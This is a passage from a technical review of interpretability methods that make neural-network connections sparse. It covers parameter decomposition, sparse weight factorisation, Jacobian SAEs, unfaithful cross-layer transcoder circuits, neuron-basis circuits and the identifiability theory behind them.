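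where $W$ has two rows and five columns, one column per feature. When only the third feature is on, only the third column matters and the others could be zero. The natural split therefore has five components, each with one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. Standard matrix methods such as the singular value decomposition can't find them, because they produce at most two components for a matrix with two rows.

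*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method's loss trains the components to add up to the original weights, the $k$ most important components on each input to reproduce the network's output, and each component to have low rank. It estimates importance from gradients. On the toy network, it found components that pointed almost exactly along the five columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but that averaged only 89% of the correct length.

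This version is expensive, because every component is as large as the whole network. It also requires researchers to know roughly how many components an input needs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, address both problems. Their components are rank-one matrices $U_c V_c^T$, each of which reads one direction of its layer's input and writes one direction of its output. A small trained network predicts each component's importance $g_c(x)$, between 0 and 1, for each input. The method then weakens the components at random:

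$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c, \qquad r_c \sim \text{Uniform}(0, 1), \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^T .$$

A component with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with an importance of 0 gets a random strength anywhere between 0 and 1. For $N$ parameters, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac1N \Big\lVert W - \sum_c U_c V_c^T \Big\rVert^2 + \beta_1\, D\big(f(x|W'),\, f(x|W)\big) + \beta_2 \sum_c |g_c(x)|^p ,$$

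with the sums running over all layers. The first term makes the components add up to the original weights. In the second, $D$ measures how much the random weakening changes the network's output, so it punishes calling a component unimportant when the network needs it. The third pushes the importances toward zero. The full method also repeats the second term with only one layer weakened at a time, which makes training less noisy.

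On the five-feature network, the average cosine similarity rose to 1.000 and the components had 99% of the correct length. Of the 20 components the method used, 15 ended up negligibly small.

Another toy network computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons. Both methods split its input matrix into 100 components, one for each function. The earlier method also split the output matrix into about 100 components, but the stochastic method found 50. Nearly all of these are needed on every input, so they amount to one indivisible block. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier split was wrong and came from a poor choice of $k$. Their own method also split the block into about 100 pieces when they made the penalty on importance too strong. Sparse components alone are therefore weak evidence that the network computes with them, since the penalty can create them.

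### Decomposing language models

The 2026 adversarial version applied this approach to an ordinary language model with 67 million parameters. It trains the components to withstand both random weakening and the most damaging weakening that a short search can find. This is the method used in the earlier comparison in which an adversary chose what to remove.

Bushnaq and colleagues also added a penalty on components that are important on many tokens. Rank-one components can still combine two unrelated jobs, one for positive and one for negative inputs. A penalty on importance alone does not favor separating jobs that never occur together, because the number of components per token stays the same. The new penalty multiplies a component's total importance $n$ by $\log_2(1 + n)$. One component with full importance on 200 tokens has a penalty of 200 × 7.65 = 1,530, while two components with full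 importance on 100 tokens each have a combined penalty of 2 × 100 × 6.66 = 1,332, so the new penalty favors splitting the jobs.

Of the 9,972 components that remained in use, the model needed an average of 205 per token, or about 2%. With all components at full strength, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the important ones switched on, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The sparse description therefore leaves out much of what the model learned after that point.

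At equal sparsity, the decomposition damaged the model's predictions less than transcoders did. But it was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer. When the methods were trained on matching objectives, the decomposition no longer had a consistent advantage, although the transcoders' results still depended more on the choice of objective than the decomposition's did.

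*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) extends parameter decomposition to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, splitting them into 442,368 components. When the model had to work out which of two people receives a gift, removing one pair of components from the query and key weights largely suppressed an attention pattern that earlier research had found to be important. This is direct evidence that a connection between two components can have a specific function, though the decomposition didn't separate every mechanism this finely.

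These losses limit how many components the model needs on one input, but not how many other components each one affects. Turner and colleagues point out that virtual weights between such components would also have interference, because the components still pass information to each other through the residual stream. Parameter decomposition may provide better units, but it doesn't guarantee sparse connections between them.

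### Writing a matrix as two sparse ones

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (August 2026), by Chuanhao Yan, Xuhan Huang and colleagues, limits the number of connections directly. It approximates a weight matrix $W$ by the product of two sparse matrices:

$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}_h \lVert hW - hAB \rVert_2^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \lVert A \rVert_0 + \lVert B \rVert_0 \le K .$$

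Here $h$ is an activation vector from sample text and $K$ is the total number of nonzero entries allowed. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a new unit between input and output. The unit reads from the inputs where its column of $A$ is nonzero and writes to the outputs where its row of $B$ is nonzero. In the example of word endings, a unit between the two groups of tokens could replace a million connections with 2,000.

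The solver comes from research on compressing models. It updates one matrix while holding the other fixed, keeps the largest entries, and then does the same for the other matrix. It needs far less data than the transcoders used for comparison. For one matrix in GPT-2 small, the solver needed 16,384 tokens to keep the model's loss within 0.001 of the original, while the transcoders needed about two million. For one matrix in the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-27B, the solver needed 2,048 tokens and the transcoders needed at least 67 million.

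To find circuits, Yan and colleagues ranked the units by their estimated effect on a task, kept the top ones and fixed the rest at their average values. On all four tasks they tried with GPT-2, the sparse factors needed fewer connections than transcoders or a modified version of adversarial parameter decomposition to preserve the same share of task performance. Results on Qwen models followed the same trend.

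The counting method explains part of this advantage. The GPT-2 matrix connects 3,072 neurons to 768 residual channels. A transcoder latent can connect to all of them, so it counts as up to 3,840 connections. A unit in the sparse factorisation has 1,536 on average, which gives the factorisation a 2.5-fold advantage if both circuits have the same number of units. Yan and colleagues also report needing fewer units. However, their factorisation has only 768 units, compared with at least 3,072 transcoder latents, so each unit may account for more of the computation.

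These circuits are only relatively sparse. An average unit has 1,536 connections, reading from 1,344 neurons and writing to 192 residual channels, many of which may respond to several unrelated things. A stricter limit halves the number of connections per unit, but replacing this one matrix then raises the model's loss by 0.008.

Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with sparse factorisations is harder because the errors accumulate. With about a third as many nonzero entries as the originals, the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero values, without changing which entries were zero, reduced it to 3.44. A model that the researchers trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens. The factorisation and fine-tuning used about 21 million tokens, not counting the text GPT-2 was originally trained on. We can also infer little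 from this comparison about the far sparser models that Gao and colleagues trained.

On two of the four tasks, both models had circuits of similar size. On the other two, removing the circuit affected performance in the factorised model but barely did so in the model trained from scratch, possibly because the researchers allowed only MLP neurons in the circuits of the model trained from scratch. One of these two tasks, identifying who receives a gift, is known to depend heavily on attention.

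There is some evidence that individual units are meaningful. Yan and colleagues took six of the top-ranked units in a circuit for comparing years and examined them on unrelated text. Four of them responded to numbers, quantities or measurements. In one attention head, removing a single query unit changed an attention weight by as much as 0.775 and moved most of the head's attention to the first token.

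Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the units aren't unique, since a different text sample, starting point or limit on connections could produce others. A simple check would be to factorise the same matrix several times and see whether a circuit's main units recur. Yan and colleagues also claim only that the extracted circuits explain particular tasks under a particular test, not that they explain the whole model.

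## How connection sparsity compares with activation sparsity

Activation sparsity means much the same thing in every method, namely that few latents are active on any one token. Connection sparsity varies more, since researchers have made derivatives, weights, attention edges and the inputs to neurons sparse, with very different tradeoffs.

| Method | What becomes sparse | Scope | Zeros | When | Parts covered | Largest language model | Main cost |
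|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE, for comparison | Active latents | Each token | Exact | After training | Activations at one point | GPT-4 | One dictionary per layer |
| Local Interaction Basis | Influence between rotated coordinates | All inputs | Small values | After training | Attention and MLP layers | GPT-2 small | Linear algebra on sample data |
| Jacobian SAE | Derivatives between latents | Each token | Small values | After training | One MLP | Pythia-410m | About twice the time of one SAE |
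| Staircase SAE | Nothing directly; layers share latents | – | – | After training | Residual stream | GPT-2 small | Larger dictionaries in later layers |
| S2S | Nothing directly; latents predict the next layer's latents | – | – | After training | Whole layers | About 2 billion parameters | Two training phases |
| Crosscoder with neuron penalty | Latents that share a neuron | Each token | Small values | After training | MLP neurons | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | Worse reconstruction |
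| Weight-sparse transformer | Weights | All inputs | Exact | During training | Attention and MLPs | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| Sparse attention | Edges between tokens | Each input | Exact | Fine-tuning | Attention | OLMo-7B | 14 days on one chip; slightly higher loss |
| Pruned virtual weights | Direct connections between units | All inputs | Exact | After training | Whole one-layer model | 2.9 million parameters | Tens of millions of connections remain |
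| Sparse factorisation | Entries of two factor matrices | All inputs | Exact | After training | Single weight matrices | Qwen3.5-27B, one matrix | A few thousand tokens per matrix |

Parameter decomposition is not in the table because it limits how many weight components are active, which is closer to activation sparsity.

What a reader can conclude depends mostly on whether a method makes connections sparse on each token or across all inputs. A penalty applied to each token separately allows a different small set of connections every time, so a latent with three incoming connections on any one token could have hundreds over a whole dataset. A zero in a weight matrix applies to every input, including untested ones. But a method that covers all inputs must keep every connection that is useful on some input, which is partly why so many virtual weights survive pruning.

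The methods also differ in whether they change the model being studied. Jacobian SAEs and penalised crosscoders leave it unchanged, while weight-sparse training and sparse attention produce a different model. Someone who wants to explain a model already in use needs either a method that doesn't change it or good evidence that the new model works the same way.

Most of the headline results use different measures. Jacobian SAEs are measured by the share of derivatives above a threshold, and penalised crosscoders by the share of a neuron's input that comes from one latent. Weight-sparse models have circuits with about one-sixteenth as many edges, and sparse attention reduces edges by a factor of up to 97. These two reductions aren't directly comparable because each edge in a weight-sparse model is a single weight, while one attention edge can carry hundreds of connections between features. Even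 counts of the same kind of edge can differ, depending on whether researchers set removed units to zero or fix them at their average. Fillingham and colleagues did test Jacobian and Staircase SAEs on the same benchmark, though mostly with a toy model.

### Is connection sparsity necessary for understanding?

Farnik and colleagues argue that it is. They compare a Python function that takes five arguments with one that takes 32,000, about the number of latents in one of their dictionaries. The second would be nearly impossible to reason about. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

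1. To understand a large computation, a person has to break it into parts and understand each part.
2. A person can understand a part only if it depends on few other parts.
3. So people can understand a model only if it has a description with meaningful parts and few connections between them.

The first premise is reasonable if the goal is to turn a whole model into readable source code, as it is for Farnik and colleagues. Many practical uses of interpretability need less. A researcher can steer a model with an SAE latent, or monitor when the latent is active, without knowing what it depends on.

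Some behaviour may also have no short description. If a model has memorised 10,000 unrelated phone numbers, no explanation can be much shorter than the list. This case is harmless, because each entry is easy to read separately. It would be worse if a model made a judgement by combining thousands of weak cues, each with its own unrelated weight. Both premises could then be true, and it would follow that people can't understand this behaviour. A penalty on connections would either fail or produce a sparse graph that leaves out most of the cues.

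The second premise is too strong, because a function can depend on many inputs and still be simple. A function that averages 32,000 numbers uses all of them, but it can be written in one line of code. The bracket counter in the weight-sparse models is a real example, since it averages over every token in the context. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) gives an example from physics. Countless rays of sunlight affect the angle of each shadow, but the mechanism is simple because the rays are parallel and all act in almost the same way.

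In these cases, one rule covers many connections. Storing 32,000 unrelated weights at 8 bits each takes 32 kilobytes, but if the weights are all equal, one number is enough. A function with few arguments isn't necessarily simple, either. If it has five arguments that can each take ten values, a full table of the function has 100,000 rows, and the function may have no shorter description.

A defender of the premise could reply that a good summary adds a new unit, such as "the average", and that everything downstream then has a single connection to it, as would happen with the units for "ends a word" and "begins a word" that Turner and colleagues propose. This reply supports a weaker premise, that each part must have a short description, which having few connections is one way to achieve. A penalty that counts connections misses the other ways. For example, it treats 32,000 equal weights the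 same as 32,000 unrelated weights, even though the equal weights have a much shorter description.

Another objection is that researchers could leave interpretation to automated systems, which could read much denser descriptions than people can. Farnik replies that if no sparse description exists, an automated system could only give people an explanation with the same dense connections, whether in words, code or equations, and they still couldn't follow it.

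This is a good answer if people have to understand the model themselves. It is weaker if they only need a reliable answer to a narrow question, or a proof that a computer can check. They would then have to trust the machine that analyzes the model, which is a different problem from understanding the model but not obviously a harder one. An automated researcher might also find a short summary that people had missed.

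Overall, the argument makes a good case for looking for sparse connections, but it doesn't show that interpretability is impossible without them.

### Sparse activations can give the wrong connections

A dictionary with sparse activations can reproduce a model's outputs and still misrepresent how the model computes them, which is a more direct reason to care about connections during training.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a network that takes the absolute value of each input separately, $y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$. He trained a transcoder to imitate it. Most of the training inputs were random, but 5% were copies of one point $p$, which is 1 in the first three dimensions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a latent for that point:

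$$y \mathrel{+}= p\;\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, this latent has the value 1 on $p$ and adds 1 to each of the first three outputs. One active latent then does the work of three, so the sparsity penalty rewards it. But the original network has no special treatment of $p$, and the Jacobians for the first three dimensions show the difference:

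$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{latent}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The latent makes every output seem to depend on all three inputs. As with shape and colour, the description with fewer active latents has more connections.

Olah's remedy is to add the squared difference between the two Jacobians, $\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$, to the training loss. Training can estimate this term with random vectors instead of computing the full matrices. In the toy example, the term removed the latent for $p$, but some of the other latents came out slightly mixed. Unlike the penalty in Jacobian SAEs, it pushes the transcoder toward the network's own connections, whether these are sparse or dense. Olah describes the note as very preliminary, and he doesn't think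 a transcoder should match the Jacobian exactly, because superposition adds entries to it that are unrelated to the active features.

Dictionaries that span several layers can go wrong in a further way, by skipping steps. The ICML 2026 paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can each write to several layers, on a network with a known circuit. The network determines whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true, with +1 for true and −1 for false. It does this in two layers:

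$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1), \\ i &= \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1). \end{aligned}$$

The first layer compares the members of each pair, and the second checks that both comparisons succeeded. A longer write-up on LessWrong, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, reports that the transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second layer. Eight latents in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four input combinations for which the answer is true and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. A reader of this circuit would conclude that $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ have no effect on $i$, but cutting the link between the two layers in the real network breaks the computation.

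In this example, activation sparsity favours a complete lookup table, while connection sparsity favours the real circuit. A faithful dictionary has one latent for each of $e$ to $i$. On average, 1.25 of these latents are active, and together they have 12 incoming connections. The lookup table needs a latent for each of the 12 input combinations on which at least one comparison succeeds. On average, only 0.75 of these are active, but each needs connections to all four inputs, for a total of 48.

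The trained transcoder matched neither of these. It had about two latents active at a time, more than the faithful dictionary. The experiment shows that training can produce a shortcut, but the number of active latents doesn't explain why it produced this one.

The researchers attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which rises very little when a latent writes to more layers. The usual penalty depends on the length of all the latent's decoder vectors concatenated into one. If a latent writes to nine layers with a strength of 1 in each, that length is $\sqrt{9} = 3$, whereas nine separate latents that each write to one layer with the same strength have a total length of 9. The researchers suggest penalizing the sum of the separate vectors' lengths instead. A commenter who had tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active latents were spread over the layers.

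There are also possible signs of the problem in language models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer, showed no such pattern under otherwise matched training. In circuits for Gemma 2 2B built with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution to the model's top prediction came from the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders it built up evenly over all layers.

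The researchers then examined how Gemma completes a well-known software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer transcoders contained latents for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these latents changed the prediction to "selling" in the real licence and shifted predictions toward similar forms, such as "publishing" and "printing", in an invented one. They found no such latents in the cross-layer transcoder, whose circuit suggested pure memorisation.

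The intervention worked on the invented text, which is good evidence that the model uses general grammar here. But the researchers acknowledge that no one knows the true circuit in Gemma, and that the per-layer transcoders could have introduced some of the intermediate steps. For the toy network, a commenter proposed a further check using inputs other than +1 and −1. A faithful replacement should still match the network on these inputs, while a lookup table probably would not.

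### Sparse circuits in ordinary neurons

Dictionaries can thus introduce errors of their own, so it is useful to know how well a circuit can do without one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits with and without dictionaries on Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose the verb form that agrees with a subject, for example "are" instead of "is" after "The parents". Each of the four sentence types had 300 pairs of prompts for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it.

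To score a circuit $C$, they fixed all other units at their average values and measured $m$, the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

$M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit fixed. The reverse test, called completeness, fixes only the circuit. A good circuit scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second.

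Arora and colleagues identify two reasons why neurons looked bad in earlier comparisons. First, those studies used the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons inside the MLP. Switching to the neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, earlier work mostly ranked units with integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplication for the current input and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores, and neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of SAE latents.

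The circuits are sparse in their nodes but much less sparse in their connections. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible edges between them on each example. They needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness, an average of 100 incoming edges per neuron. They describe this as 10% of the possible edges, but it is at least 20% if the maximum is 500,000.

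Even this result is a weak test of the connections. As the paper describes the procedure, the evaluation fixes a neuron at its average once it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, but edges between the remaining neurons seem to stay in place. Ranking edges also seems to be a poor way to find a small circuit, since 200 neurons, with at most 19,900 pairs between them, scored better than circuits with 100,000 ranked edges.

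Arora and colleagues also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method picked out 257 neurons. They chose 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing five of the six groups changed the model's top prediction in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

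These results weaken the case for training a dictionary just to get circuits with few units, but leave more room for methods that reduce connections. The 100,000 edges are far too many to read, and Arora and colleagues say that even a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They want better ways to group neurons and describe them automatically, so that software would do some of the interpretation.

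Weight-sparse training has the clearest claim to improve on plain neurons, because Gao and colleagues measured their 16-fold reduction in edges against circuits of neurons and channels in ordinary models. However, their dense models were tiny compared with Llama, and they did not use RelP to find the circuits. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing every new dictionary-learning method with plain neurons, and the same advice makes sense for connection sparsity. A Jacobian SAE should have fewer important connections than the neurons of the model it describes, not just fewer than an ordinary SAE.

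### Can a sparse Jacobian pick out the true variables?

Many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations. If a network computes with certain variables, it would be useful to know whether the dictionary with the sparsest connections must contain them. Statisticians call hidden variables identifiable if the data determine them, apart from trivial changes such as reordering.

The closest theory comes from nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), where the goal is to recover $n$ independent hidden sources $s$ from observed variables $x = f(s)$ without knowing the mixing function $f$. This is impossible without further assumptions, because there are infinitely many ways to turn $x$ into independent variables that are still mixtures of the sources.

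Zheng and colleagues prove that sparsity can solve the problem. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of positions where the Jacobian of $f$ is nonzero for at least some inputs, and let $\mathcal{F}_{i,:}$ be the sources that affect observed variable $i$. The theorem assumes the following:

- The function $f$ is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is smooth. This requires as many observed variables as sources.
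- The Jacobian varies enough between inputs. For each observed variable, its rows at different inputs have to span all the directions that its sources allow, along with a related technical condition.
- The estimated function $\hat f$ fits the data and has no more nonzero positions than the true one, $|\hat{\mathcal{F}}| \le |\mathcal{F}|$.
- For every source $k$, there is a set $C_k$ of observed variables that have only this source in common:

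$$\bigcap_{i \in C_k} \mathcal{F}_{i,:} = \{k\}.$$

Zheng and colleagues call the last condition structural sparsity. If all four conditions hold, each estimated source is an invertible function of exactly one true source, though the theorem doesn't determine the order or scale of the sources.

Suppose $x_1$ depends on $s_1$ and $s_2$, $x_2$ on $s_1$ and $s_3$, and $x_3$ on $s_2$ and $s_3$. Then $x_1$ and $x_2$ share only $s_1$, $x_1$ and $x_3$ share only $s_2$, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ share only $s_3$. If every observed variable depended on all three sources, the condition would fail.

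The proof works because mixing the true sources usually adds connections. Take two independent, normally distributed sources with the same variance, where $x_1 = s_1$ and $x_2 = s_2$. The variables $(s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(s_1 - s_2)/\sqrt2$ are also independent and normal, so we can't tell from their distribution that they aren't the true sources. But each observed variable depends on both of them, which makes four connections instead of two. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) cites earlier evidence that an L1 penalty on a decoder's Jacobian helps rule out such rotations in practice, and presents its own results as a theoretical justification.

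Zheng and colleagues also replaced L0 with an L1 penalty in their experiments. On data that met the assumptions, their method recovered the sources well. On simple pictures of triangles, it found variables that correspond to rotation, width, height and grey level. But the theorem is about the number of nonzero entries, so it gives no guarantee for a Jacobian whose entries are merely small.

For overcomplete dictionaries, several assumptions fail:

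- **Invertibility.** A map from 32,000 latents to about 1,000 dimensions can't be invertible. Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, relax this requirement only in the other direction, for more observed variables than sources. They still require the Jacobian to have full column rank, which is impossible for a matrix with more columns than rows.
- **Independence.** Features in language depend on each other, just as "short" implies "starts with S". Zheng and Zhang allow some dependent sources, but only with extra information such as a label that changes how those sources behave.
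- **A perfect fit.** SAEs always leave some reconstruction error.
- **Structural sparsity.** Nobody knows whether language models satisfy it. Features that always affect the same later features would violate it.

A further problem for a pair of Jacobian SAEs is that training chooses the latents on both sides, whereas the theorem treats the observed variables as given. In the example with two sources, the latents on both sides could be the sum and the difference. Each output would still depend on one input, so there would be two connections, as with the true variables. The same problem arises in the linear networks that Bushnaq and colleagues analysed, where suitable rotations can always connect the features of neighbouring layers one to one. Sparse connections alone therefore can't identify features that a layer passes on unchanged, or any features in a linear network. A Jacobian SAE has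 to rely on its limit on active latents to identify them.

Activation sparsity has a theory of identifiability that does cover overcomplete dictionaries. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition that if the spark is greater than $2m$, no vector can have two different descriptions with at most $m$ active latents. For example, three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane have a spark of 3, so descriptions with one active latent are unique. Descriptions with two active latents are not unique, at least when latents can be negative, because adding the first two directions gives the same vector as subtracting the third.

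This condition takes the dictionary as known. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable latents. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different latents on the same input. They show that the latents are nearly identifiable if the dictionary roughly preserves lengths,

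$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1 + \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 ,$$

for every $z$ that uses only the latents active on some two inputs from the data. The result also needs enough variety in which latents occur together. In particular, no two latents may always appear as a pair. An SAE design based on these ideas was more stable than a standard TopK SAE and had a lower reconstruction error.

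Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between separate training runs, so a dictionary could be stable across runs and still be wrong. But if two runs disagree, at least one of them has missed the true variables. Researchers could apply the same test to connections by training Jacobian SAEs from several random starting points and checking whether the penalty makes the latents, and the connections between them, agree more often than they do in ordinary SAEs.
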